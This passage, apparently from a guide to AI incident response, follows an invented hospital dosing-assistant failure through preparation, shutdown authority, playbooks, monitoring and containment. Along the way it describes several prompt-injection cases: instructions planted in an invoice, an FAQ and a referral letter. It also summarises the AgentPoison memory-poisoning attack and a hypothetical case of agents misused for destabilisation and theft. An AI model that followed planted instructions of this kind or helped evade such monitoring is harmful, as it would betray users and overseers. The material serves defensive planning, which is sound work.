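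A team can set a first rating from facts it already has and revise it later. The hospital can tell on Wednesday that the assistant is still recommending doses, that another error of this size could kill someone, and that a nurse may be the only person who could stop it. Those facts justify treating the incident as serious that evening, even if the hospital later learns that a tired doctor mistyped a number.

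## Preparing: plans, roles and the authority to switch a system off

By Wednesday evening the hospital in the dosing case has good reason to treat its incident as serious, but someone still has to decide whether to switch the assistant off. The night pharmacist wants to, but doesn't know whether she is allowed. The IT manager considers it a medical decision, and the manufacturer's support line doesn't open until eight. While they look for someone to ask, the assistant keeps recommending doses. The hospital could have settled who decides in an afternoon's meeting before the launch.

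### Knowing what is running

Responders can't switch off or replace a system they don't know about. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) therefore calls for an inventory of every model in production as part of preparation, listing each model's owner, data and risks and how much the organisation depends on it. The inventory should also cover datasets, prompts and dependencies (the outside software and services the system needs). For the dosing assistant, the manufacturer's entry would give the version of the developer's model, the manufacturer's standing instructions for the model, the source of the kidney results and the hospitals that use the assistant. Anyone who checked the entry on Wednesday would see that the model had changed two days before the patient bled.

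Suppliers could provide part of this information. Japan's AI Safety Institute describes a G7 proposal for an AI "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a system's components, including its models, datasets, licences and infrastructure. The Institute notes that such a list helps people trace where a component came from but doesn't help them detect when the running system has started to misbehave.

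AI systems also use their own accounts, keys and access tokens. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, draws on his work running the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents. He finds that these credentials never appear in the inventories that responders use. A team that cancels a stolen key to block an attacker may also stop the company's payments if it doesn't know what depends on the key. Saul recommends giving each credential a human owner and testing in advance how to revoke it.

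### A plan for the weeks without a cause

Brennen says in guidance from In-Q-Tel that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because the cause of an AI failure can take weeks to find. The plan describes what to do with the system in the meantime. For the dosing assistant, it could be a single paragraph: doctors go back to the printed dosing chart, a pharmacist checks each prescription, and the manufacturer keeps a copy of the faulty version for investigators. Writing the plan may reveal that nobody has updated the chart for three years, while there is still time to fix it before launch.

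Brennen lists nine topics that an organisation's AI incident policy should address:

1. who takes part in the response
2. who makes decisions during an incident
3. how to triage AI incidents
4. how to reproduce and verify an incident
5. when to keep watching and when to step in
6. how to keep a chain of custody for the affected systems and data
7. how to communicate during and after the incident
8. who is accountable for the response
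9. who will revise the policy over time

Most of these would fit any security policy, but the fourth is harder for AI. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a technician who re-enters the patient's details on Thursday and gets a correct dose has learned very little. A useful procedure would specify which model version to use and how many times to repeat the test. The choice between watching and stepping in comes from cybersecurity, where a team may want to study an intruder's methods before shutting them out, but watching is hard to justify when patients are receiving the doses.

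### Who may take a model offline

CoSAI offers an example of how to divide the work among four roles. The incident commander is the person in charge of the response.

| Task | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Final authority | Does the work | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate the technical cause | Consulted | Final authority, does the work | Informed | Informed |
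| Take the model offline | Final authority | Does the work | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Final authority | Does the work |
| Write the review afterwards | Final authority | Does the work | Consulted | Consulted |

The pharmacist would have found an answer in the third row, if the hospital had a commander on call at night. But if "consulted" means that the commander must wait for a lawyer to ring back, the model stays online in the meantime. A plan could let the commander act first and consult afterwards whenever people are in danger.

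The table also leaves out anyone who understands what harm switching the system off would do. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the table, and a hospital would need to add a senior doctor, because without the assistant its junior doctors may make dosing errors of their own. Saul reports that AWS's customers improvise at this point, and that their containment can do more damage than the attacker did. Killing an agent halfway through a task corrupts the records it was changing, and going back to an older model breaks other services that rely on the new one. He recommends a decision tree for each component, setting out what the component does for the business, the ways to contain it, the consequences of each and who has the authority to accept those consequences.

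Airlines divide this authority differently. Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires them to run a safety management system with four components: a safety policy, risk management, checks that the safety measures work, and training and communication. Each airline must name an accountable executive, who answers for safety even when delegating the work, and must coordinate its emergency plan with those of the organisations it works with. But people much lower in the organisation can stop a flight. At US airlines, a flight cannot leave until the captain and a ground dispatcher both agree that it can be made safely, so either can prevent it from leaving.

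An AI deployer could copy this arrangement by letting any pharmacist suspend the assistant on her own ward, the medical director suspend it across the hospital, and only the manufacturer's safety officer suspend it for all 40 hospitals. Restarting should probably take more authority than stopping, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. But if an AI system is balancing a power grid, a mistaken stop could be more dangerous.

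### Inside a playbook

A CoSAI playbook should have six parts: a description of the incident type, how to detect it, how to judge its severity and whom to notify, a checklist of containment steps, detailed steps for repair and recovery, and communication templates that managers have approved in advance. The templates save time because few people write well to worried customers under pressure.

CoSAI includes six sample playbooks in a format that software can execute. The one for prompt injection proceeds as follows:

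1. Software scans user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's own configuration for known patterns of attack.
2. If it finds one, the next step depends on where the planted text came from.
3. If a user typed it, the playbook suspends the session and calls for a person to review the messages.
4. If it came from a retrieved document, the playbook filters the document, ranks it lower or removes it.
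5. If it was in the agent's configuration, the playbook takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
6. In all three cases it alerts the security team and records the incident.

The branching is sensible because a hostile user needs a different response from an innocent user whose assistant has read a hostile web page. But the playbook checks only for known patterns, so its first step would miss a new kind of attack. It also lacks severity criteria and a communication plan, two of CoSAI's six parts.

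The order of the steps also affects who has the authority to switch a system off. The playbook's fifth step takes the agent offline before the security team receives an alert, whereas CoSAI's table of roles gives that decision to the incident commander. If software runs the playbook, somebody makes that decision months earlier, by approving the playbook. Japan's AI Safety Institute goes further and imagines software that would diagnose a fault in a model's training data and restore the model before any human steps in. An organisation that wants this would need to name who decides what the software may stop and who can overrule the software.

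Staff also have to practise. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an invented incident, and drills in which engineers test and time the containment steps. In-Q-Tel's exercise is an hour-long role-play. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector just as officials are using it to judge a video that could set off an international crisis. Saul wants machine-learning engineers and business owners to join these exercises, since many of the engineers have never taken part in an incident response. NIST, NSA and CISA include staff readiness among their ten practices.

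### When several companies run one system

The hospital can't inspect the developer's model, and if the manufacturer rents its servers, a cloud company may hold some of the logs. Each organization needs something from the others before it can respond properly.

CoSAI divides duties between "providers" (including model developers, agent developers and hosts) and "consumers" (including application developers and the organisations that use their products). Providers should make the model robust, train it to behave safely, secure the infrastructure it runs on and build in standard guardrails. Consumers should control the prompts and the information they give the model, filter its outputs, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

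These duties mostly concern prevention, and the split leaves gaps once something has gone wrong. The manufacturer and the hospital both count as consumers, so it is unclear which of them should watch for wrong doses. The split also assigns detection to organisations that may not know the model has changed.

The AI Safety Institute illustrates the result with an invented case. Company A develops a model, company B builds a planning agent on it, and company C uses the agent to run a warehouse. The agent reads a report that contains planted instructions and ships an order that nobody authorised. Company A tells C that its model is normal, and company B says the command was unexpected. C has too little information about the AI to check either answer, so the investigation stalls and C goes back to running the warehouse by hand. Both suppliers may well be telling the truth, since the model followed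 an instruction, as it was built to do, and the instruction didn't come from B.

In a second scenario, a base model's developer says its model is sound, while the company that trained it further has kept too few logs to show what it did. The customer has damaged its relationship with a business partner by passing on the model's mistakes.

Contracts can prevent some of this. CoSAI says they must define each party's role in an incident, and Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies in *Thought for the week* to start adding AI incident terms to their vendor agreements. For the dosing assistant, useful terms would include notice before the model changes, the right to return to the previous version for some months, a minimum period for keeping logs, and a phone number that reaches someone at night who can suspend the service. A large hospital group could probably get these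 terms from the manufacturer. It is less certain that the manufacturer could get them from a leading AI developer, because the manufacturer may be one of thousands of customers on standard terms.

CISA's playbook covers what to tell others about an attack. Between incidents, CISA encourages its partners to share information about malicious activity and trends they have noticed. When there is an incident or vulnerability, it asks them to describe it, when and how they found it, which AI systems it affects, any technical traces of the attacker, and what they have done about it. Providers, developers and adopters use the same checklist, though they can't all fill in the same parts. A deployer would know the effects, a developer would know the model version, and a cloud host would have the network traces. Companies could therefore also use the checklist as a list of questions to ask each other.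 In the dosing case, probably nobody would send it to CISA, because there was no attack.

### Listing the hazards first

CoSAI's playbooks start from known types of attack, while medical device makers start from their own product. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a manufacturer writes down the device's intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, then lists the hazards and traces how each could lead to harm. It estimates each risk, which the standard defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer first tries to design it out, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and relies on warnings and training only for what remains. It has to revisit the analysis if it learns something new after the device is sold.

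Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, goes through a system part by part. Engineers ask how each part could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. Traditionally they score severity (S), frequency of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D) from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores:

risk priority number = S × O × D

Multiplying the scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection can give a misleading ranking. A rare failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, and a frequent nuisance 3 × 7 × 3 = 63, which puts the nuisance first. In 2019 the car industry's joint handbook replaced the multiplication with a priority table that gives the most weight to severity.

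A small table for the dosing assistant, without scores, might look like this:

| Failure | Effect | Detection | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model update changes how the assistant uses kidney results | Overdose and bleeding | Manufacturer runs 500 standard cases after every update | Manufacturer restores the previous version; doctors use the dosing chart until then |
| The assistant receives another patient's results | Dose too high or too low | Software compares patient numbers | Assistant withholds its recommendation; doctor uses the chart |
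| The service goes down | No recommendation | Alarm after one minute | Doctors use the chart |
| Doctors stop checking the recommendations | Errors reach patients | Pharmacist tracks how often doctors change a dose | Hospital requires a second signature |
| Someone plants instructions in a referral letter | Attacker influences the dose | Filter flags instructions in letters | Hospital blocks the letter and calls the security team |

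Only the last row involves an attacker, so a security team writing the plan alone could easily miss the other four. Three of the responses depend on the dosing chart, so keeping it up to date may be the most useful preparation the hospital can make. The standard cases in the first row would probably have revealed the faulty update on Monday if they had included enough patients with weak kidneys.

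The method works here because the assistant does one job. The developer of the underlying model could not complete such a table, because people use the model for everything from writing software to talking about their divorces, so no intended use limits the possible effects. Failure mode analysis also needs parts, and engineers can't identify the part of a language model that deals with kidneys. Failure rates are also hard to estimate, because they depend on what people ask and can change with every update. Makers of medical devices had a similar problem with ordinary software, and under the 2006 edition of their software standard, IEC 62304, they had to assume a 100% probability of failure.

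The developer can also assume that the model will at some point do serious harm in a way nobody listed, and prepare responses that work whatever the cause, such as withdrawing a version, disabling a tool or warning every deployer within an hour. It would still depend on deployers to draw up tables for their own uses.

### One plan or two

An organisation with a security response plan can extend it to AI or build a separate process for harm that no attacker caused. Most published advice favours extending the plan. CoSAI's guidance builds on SP 800-61 and covers only what is specific to AI. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, keeps the familiar incident response phases and also draws on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

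The AI Safety Institute describes its approach as an overlay on the existing incident response cycle. The approach adds two criteria, observability (how far staff can see what the AI is doing and why) and controllability (how far they can limit the damage). Staff who can stop a system but can't see what is wrong with it tend to shut down far more than they need to.

Hengesbaugh, who gives the best practical reasons for a single plan, would add a sub-procedure for AI to the existing playbook. He argues that a standalone process would add work and confusion in a large company, and that AI incidents often overlap with security, privacy and intellectual property issues. Staff also know from earlier incidents who takes charge, how to bring in outside firms and how to keep legal advice confidential.

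Some speakers at NIST's May workshop defended the existing approach. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Saul calls the response to AI incidents "not a new discipline" but the same cycle with new assets, people and kinds of failure. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity thinks the cycle still applies but that agents create a specific weakness in each phase, so organisations should neither rely on the existing plan alone nor start again. To contain an agent, for example, a team has to restrict its permissions, where it would once have cut off part of a network.

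Fewer people have argued in print for a separate process, but CoSAI's framework inadvertently provides some evidence for one. Its summary counts bias, declining accuracy and harmful outputs as AI incidents. Yet all six sample playbooks deal with attacks, and the first task in triage is to confirm that the event is a security incident. The wrong doses would not count as one, so staff might send them back to the ordinary queue of software faults. A security team that extends its own plan can easily mention harm without an attacker in the introduction but include no procedure for handling it.

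The two kinds of incident also call for different habits. Security teams limit who knows about an incident to avoid alerting the attacker, but in the dosing case the right response is to warn the other 39 hospitals at once. The person best able to judge the harm there is a doctor or pharmacist, who has no role in most security plans. NIST plans separate streams of work for the two categories, which lends this view some support, but that plan concerns how NIST writes guidance and doesn't mean that every company needs two teams.

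A single intake point for incident reports seems essential, because at first nobody knows what kind of incident it is. With two intake points, each team could decide that a report belongs to the other. After intake, the different kinds of incident should be handled separately. A sub-procedure of the kind Hengesbaugh recommends would be enough, provided that it has its own severity criteria and an owner outside security, and that it can continue when there is no sign of an attack.

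### How many organisations are ready

NIST's Internal Report 8621, the November report on the May workshop, covers gaps in preparedness and response and who should be responsible for what. It lists future work on new resources for developers, a clearer division of duties, monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. Companies that sign contracts now therefore have to work out the division of duties themselves.

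*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for doing this work early. The researchers asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness, though they were not among the ten most important projects. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, but the ranking is plausible, since a playbook costs little compared with projects such as tamper-proof hardware for model weights.

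ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people working in auditing, security, privacy and related fields. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*.

In the preview that ISACA (2026) published in March, 32% of respondents said they could halt an AI system within an hour in a security incident, 7% said it would take longer and 56% did not know how long it would take. Asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of IT or technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% did not know.

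ISACA sells AI training and credentials, and nothing suggests that its respondents are a random sample. Some who answered "don't know", such as auditors, may also work for organisations with good plans that they have never seen. But the respondents' jobs involve controlling technology, and if more than half of them can't say how long it would take to stop a model, a night pharmacist is unlikely to know either.

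## Detecting an AI incident

In the dosing case, the developer changed the model on Monday, but the hospital didn't learn that something was wrong until Wednesday, when a patient bled. Even an excellent response plan would have gone unused for those two days. Security teams have spent decades shortening this kind of delay, but most of their methods depend on an intruder doing something unusual.

### How a security team notices an intruder

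Security monitoring starts with logs, the records that computers keep of events such as logins, file changes and network connections. Software searches the logs in two main ways. It looks for signatures, which are known traces of attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or an internet address that criminals have used. It also looks for departures from a baseline of normal activity. In the ransomware example, Tuesday's login might have come from a country where the company has no staff, and on Saturday far more files changed on the servers than is normal for a weekend.

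Revision 3 of SP 800-61, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), recommends continuous monitoring of networks, hardware, software, buildings, staff activity and outside service providers. This produces far more events than people can read, so software has to filter them. Analysts then combine information from several sources and declare an incident if the events meet the organisation's criteria. NIST urges teams to catch attacks early because the damage may be much greater later, even though the signs may also be more obvious by then.

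None of this would catch a wrong dose. Suppose the assistant recommends 10 milligrams of the blood thinner for a patient who should get 5. A doctor with a valid account sends the request from the ward at ten in the morning. The reply arrives in the usual two seconds, at the usual length and without an error code, and 10 milligrams is the most common dose in the hospital. Nobody can tell that the dose is wrong without knowing about the patient's kidneys.

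### What CoSAI would record

Telemetry is the general name for the records a running system produces. CoSAI wants AI telemetry to include the content of requests and answers, as well as the technical events around them. It names twelve items to log across the input, processing and output stages, which sort roughly like this:

| Stage | Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Time of the request and identity of the user or machine | Who did what, and in what order |
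| Input | Full text of the prompt | Prompt injection, attempts to extract data |
| Processing | Name and version of the model | A model that nobody authorised |
| Processing | Documents the system retrieved | Poisoned documents, access to files the user shouldn't see |
| Processing | Calls to tools | An agent misusing a service or sending data out |
| Processing | Amount of text processed, response time | Mass copying of the model's answers, attempts to overload it |
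| Output | Full text of the answer | Harmful content, invented facts, leaked personal data |
| Output | The model's confidence score | Uncertainty, manipulated inputs |
| Output, over time | Drift, meaning changes in the overall pattern of inputs or outputs | Poisoning, changed conditions, declining performance |
| All stages | Session and trace identifiers | Which events belong together |

The processing records matter most when an attacker exploits an innocent person's request. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay this month's invoices, and one invoice contains hidden instructions to send the money to a different account. The prompt is harmless, and the agent's answer, "All invoices paid", looks normal. Only the retrieved invoice and the payment call reveal the attack, and an investigator needs the session identifier to connect them.

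For the dosing assistant, the model version would be the most useful record because it would reveal the update on Monday, just as an up-to-date inventory would. But the manufacturer can log the version only if the developer discloses it. If the developer offers the model under a single name that always points to the newest version, the log will show the same name before and after Monday's update.

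CoSAI also suggests using language models to flag suspicious conversations, and having people review those conversations and a sample of high-risk operations. It says the monitoring models need strong security controls of their own, presumably because the text they read may contain instructions aimed at them.

### Confidence and drift

Two of the signals in the table, both based on the model's confidence score, are weaker than they look. CoSAI treats a very low score as a possible sign of uncertainty or attack, and an unusually high score on a manipulated input as a possible sign that an attacker has fooled the model. But a team can't recognise the second signal unless it already knows that someone manipulated the input.

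For a language model, the score usually comes from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. These measure how expected the wording was, not whether it was true. The faulty assistant could well give "10 milligrams" a very high probability because most patients take that dose. It is still reasonable to recheck an answer with a low score, but a high score is poor evidence that an answer is safe.

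Drift metrics can also miss the fault because they average over all patients. Suppose 95% of patients need 10 milligrams and the 5% with weak kidneys need 5, so the average recommendation is 9.75. After the update, the assistant recommends 10 for half of the second group. The overall average rises to 9.875, an increase of about 1.3%, which nobody would investigate. Among patients with weak kidneys, the average jumps from 5 to 7.5. A monitor that tracked this group separately would catch the fault quickly, but somebody would have had to think of kidney function beforehand. The hazard table that the manufacturer drew up before launch is therefore also a good guide to what to monitor.

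### One wrong answer, three possible causes

Japan's AI Safety Institute would call this a lack of observability, because staff can't see what the AI is doing or why. In its comparison with SP 800-61, the institute argues that conventional detection worked because the parts of an information system were fairly fixed. Engineers could decide at the design stage what would count as an anomaly and what the logs had to contain. An AI system, however, may use different documents and services for each answer.

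The Institute illustrates this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches documents or an outside service and gives the results to a model to write from. Suppose a pharmacist asks such a system how much of a drug a particular patient can take, and the answer is twice the safe dose. The documents may include an outdated or tampered guideline, an outside laboratory service may have returned another patient's kidney result, or both sources may have been right and the model made up the number.

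If the hospital logs only questions and answers, these three cases look identical, although the first requires removing a document, the second disconnecting a service, and the third changing the model. If it also logs what the search and the laboratory service returned, a technician can probably find the cause in minutes.

The Institute also wants to track a model's internal reasoning, which is much harder. A company can log every document that goes into a model, but nobody can yet reliably work out why the model wrote one number instead of another. The Institute somewhat overstates how much AI differs from ordinary software when it says that AI "autonomously updates and evolves during operation". Most language models in use stay the same between their developers' updates. The changes are mainly to the documents, instructions and services around them, which ordinary change records can cover.

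### Who noticed first at Microsoft

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, measured how often automatic monitoring misses problems. They collected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft incident records on generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, from June 2020 to February 2024, and the same number on other cloud services. They classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand to study causes and repairs. Company policy kept them from publishing exact incident counts.

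| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

For the AI services, reports from engineers and customers were false less often than reports from monitors, but for other services they were false more often. A company that sends automatic alerts about its AI services straight to its engineers and leaves customer complaints in a queue may be prioritizing the less reliable reports.

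The gap may have narrowed since then. Almost half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Most of the severe incidents also involved slow or failed services rather than wrong answers. Invalid output was the main symptom in only 14.5%. That figure probably understates how often models give bad answers, because a bad answer becomes an incident only if someone notices it.

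Chen and colleagues describe three ways to catch invalid answers automatically: asking the model to judge its own answers, training a second model on examples that people have labelled, or asking the same question several times and comparing the results. They consider none of these methods cheap or fully effective. Repeating the question should help when a model invents a different fact each time, but it would miss a fault that always produces the same wrong dose.

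The AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as those in other services. One reason is that a symptom could have many causes. Gibberish, for example, could come from a faulty chip. Engineers used improvised fixes for only 22.4% of the AI incidents, compared with 54.7% of incidents in other services, because they more often had to change code, settings or infrastructure. Bugs caused 21.5% of the AI incidents, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% of the AI incidents by changing code, because rolling back a change or adjusting a setting was faster. Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, partly because its alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide.

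Anthropic has twice relied on users to notice that its Claude models had got worse. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began complaining in early August 2025, but the company found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. When they became more frequent and persistent in late August, it investigated and found three infrastructure bugs. The company said its own evaluations had missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users complained for another month in spring 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces those complaints to three separate changes in its coding and agent products.

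### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A company could instead have software check every conversation. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 100 a day, involves a serious incident. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

real alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

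Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take 841 hours a day, or about 105 people working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would see 96 alarms per shift, and on average about one would be real. A reviewer who has just dismissed 95 alarms in a row is quite likely to dismiss the next one too, even if it is real.

The 11.0% in the Microsoft study is the share of alarms that were false. In this example that share is 99%, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of harmless conversations. The problems Microsoft's monitors looked for were easier to detect. For instance, one monitor raises an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, and a server can detect when a call has failed.

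Developers reduce reviewers' load by checking in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that run during a conversation, slower and more thorough classifiers that check flagged conversations afterwards, and periodic reviews of the combined logs. Suppose a second classifier keeps 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. Reviewers would get about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones, which a handful of people could handle, but the company would miss 14 of the 100 incidents instead of 5. The improvement depends on the second classifier making different mistakes from the first, which is doubtful if the same company trained both on similar data.

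Layering also makes trends easier to see. A daily count of about 10,000 alarms varies by roughly 100 (its square root) through chance. If the number of serious incidents doubled overnight, the 95 extra alarms would not stand out from that variation. After the second classifier, the count is about 186 and varies by about 14, so the 86 extra alarms from the same doubling would be obvious.

### Looking for danger before anyone is hurt

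Airlines learn a good deal from flights on which nothing went wrong. International rules require airlines that fly aeroplanes heavier than 27 tonnes to analyse recorded flight data routinely. Software searches the recordings for events such as a steep descent close to the ground or a late touchdown. A single fast approach may mean little, but if many crews approach the same runway too fast, the cause may be the instructions they get from air traffic control. The airline can then ask for a change before an aircraft runs off the end of the runway.

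UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, applies a similar idea to software. The manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It then attaches safety performance indicators to the argument's claims, each with a measurement and a threshold. Suppose the argument relies on the claim that the car almost never passes within a metre of a cyclist. If the cars pass that close more often than the threshold allows, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to fix the car or the argument, even if no cyclist has been hurt.

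Makers of medical devices have to watch for trends after sale. In the European Union, they must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious if the rise could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. For the dosing assistant, a rise in the number of doses nurses correct could be such a trend.

Mature high-risk industries treat the surveillance of near misses as a formal part of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six clearly describe monitoring their models' outputs, and six clearly describe channels for reporting problems. Much of the monitoring in these policies is meant to catch users who break the rules or dangerous new capabilities, and much less of it is meant to catch a gradual decline in ordinary answers. The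 companies may well do more than they publish.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a report for NIST that draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It found no trusted standards for monitoring AI after release and little agreement on baselines or on how far a system may depart from them before someone steps in. The correct answers needed to check a system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable, and human reviewers struggle to keep up as use grows. Some participants were unsure what to do after finding an anomaly. Others doubted that companies would build monitoring that their customers don't ask to pay for.

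The lack of correct answers to check replies against is a serious obstacle to detecting incidents in a general chatbot. Analysts at an airline know what a safe landing approach looks like, but nobody can write down the correct reply to a user who asks whether to leave her husband. This is a much weaker excuse for missing an incident in a system with one job. The dosing assistant's manufacturer could have compared every recommendation with the printed dosing chart and set an alert threshold for patients with weak kidneys, and it would probably then have found the fault on Monday afternoon.

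### Harm spread too thinly to notice

Some harms can be detected only by combining data from the organisations that use a system. Suppose each of the 40 hospitals normally sees two serious bleeds a month among patients on the blood thinner, and the faulty assistant adds one more every two months. Chance alone typically moves a hospital's monthly count up or down by about 1.4, so no single hospital could detect the increase. Across all 40, the monthly total would rise from 80 to 100, while chance typically moves it by only about 9. Someone with the combined figures would have good reason to investigate after the first month.

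Registries of artificial joints can reveal problems that individual surgeons might miss. In 2007 Australia's national joint registry found that surgeons were replacing the DePuy ASR, a model of artificial hip, more often than expected. An individual surgeon might have seen only a few failures and blamed the patients or the operation. The manufacturer didn't withdraw the hip in Australia until 2009 or recall it worldwide until 2010, so detecting the problem did not by itself lead to quick action.

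There is no such registry in the AI dosing case. The developer can't see the patients, and each hospital sees only its own. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download may not see users' conversations with it either. Rao and colleagues also cite a concern that harm spread over thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one of them. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool sees one rejection, which looks like any other.

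Sidhu and colleagues conclude that some of these diffuse harms can be detected only through reports from the people affected. Such reports are a weak safeguard when those people don't know an AI system was involved. For example, the patient who bled probably thinks her doctor chose the dose.

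## Containing an incident and returning the system to service

The company in the ransomware example isolated its servers, removed the attacker and restored a clean backup. All three steps are harder when the faulty part is an AI model.

Isolating an infected server stops malicious software from spreading to other machines on the network. A faulty model does harm when people or programs act on its answers. Its customers usually share one version, so isolating it means taking the service away from all of them. If the model runs an agent, stopping it doesn't undo the emails the agent has sent or the records it has changed.

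Removing the cause is harder still. An engineer can delete a malicious program, but a model's fault usually lies somewhere in billions of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably find and remove it. The developer can train the model further, but this takes time and may introduce new faults. O'Brien, Ee and Williams note in *Deployment Corrections* (2023) that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs but doesn't directly remove its ability to produce them.

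Restoring a clean copy of the model is easiest when the fault is new. In the dosing case, the developer could restore the model it was running before Monday. But if the fault comes from poisoned data or a training method that the developer has used for a year, every saved copy may have the same problem.

### What to cut off in each type of system

CoSAI suggests quick measures for any AI system, such as emergency prompt filters, rate limits and blocks on particular users. It also lists measures for specific types of system.

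| Type of system | Containment |
|---|---|
| Plain language model | Check inputs more strictly, filter outputs, lower the "temperature" (the randomness in the choice of words) |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, keep sessions apart, delete conversation history |
| Retrieval system | Quarantine the suspect source, check what the search returns |
| Agent | Disable tools, require more authorisation, cut permissions to the minimum |
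| Agent with retrieval | Combine these measures and secure the connections between the parts |

A plain language model has few parts to remove, so containment mostly acts on its inputs and outputs. Lowering the temperature may help if the model occasionally drifts into nonsense, but if it assigns the highest probability to a wrong dose, a lower temperature will make it give that dose more consistently.

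The other systems have parts that staff can remove while the rest keeps running. In CoSAI's playbook for planted memories, the team suspends the affected part of the memory and keeps the session away from users. Analysts compare the suspicious entries with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel them. For a poisoned retrieval system, the team removes the affected item from the search index, has people review its labels, and rebuilds the index.

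Both playbooks depend on finding what the attacker planted. CoSAI describes an attack called AgentPoison, in which a few chosen words in a request cause an agent to retrieve planted records and act on them. The full attack succeeded at least 63% of the time on three agents and reduced accuracy on ordinary requests by no more than 1%. An agent could therefore pass its usual tests with the planted records still in place. Wiping the entire memory after investigators have copied it is safer, but users may lose months of work.

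### When the only control is the off switch

Security teams have long contained incidents by cutting off a device, a server, a network or an account. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that AI systems lack such obvious units because models, data and outside services depend on one another so closely. A team can easily cut off too much or too little. The Institute sorts systems by its two criteria, observability and controllability, into four groups:

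| | Staff can control the system | Staff can't control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can see what it is doing** | Ideal: they contain the faulty part and keep the rest running | Limited control: they recognise the anomaly but can't intervene |
| **Staff can't see what it is doing** | Limited observation: they don't know the cause, so they stop too much | Unmanaged: the most dangerous situation |

Controllability also depends on being able to isolate individual parts of a system. Suppose a retrieval system's dataset accidentally includes personal information. The Institute warns that if staff can't find and isolate the file containing it, they may have to shut down the whole system.

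In one invented scenario, an attacker hides an instruction in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and the call-centre AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. Return requests overwhelm the warehouse, nobody can find the cause, and the company suspends its use of AI. In a better version, an AI monitor spots the change and immediately switches to a backup list. The monitor is speculative, but a backup list and a manual switch would provide much of the benefit and cost very little. The Institute recommends a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the AI system misbehaves.

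Stopping the assistant completely may still be right on the first evening. The hospital doesn't yet know on Wednesday that only patients with weak kidneys are at risk, and it has a printed dosing chart to use instead. It can bring parts of the assistant back as it learns more.

### From blocking a user to withdrawing a model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams gave the most influential early account of the options developers have between doing nothing and shutting a system down. They call these options "deployment corrections" and group them into five kinds, drawing on earlier work on safety controls.

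| What the developer restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block abusive accounts, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, reset sessions, stop customers from training it further, limit its autonomy |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools, offer only a narrower version |
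| The whole model | Withdraw it, power down its servers, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review |

Developers can combine containment measures. In one hypothetical case, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and customers use the extra capacity to build agents that run for much longer. Some of these agents turn out to be running a campaign to destabilise a small country, and others are stealing secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards before it raises the limit again.

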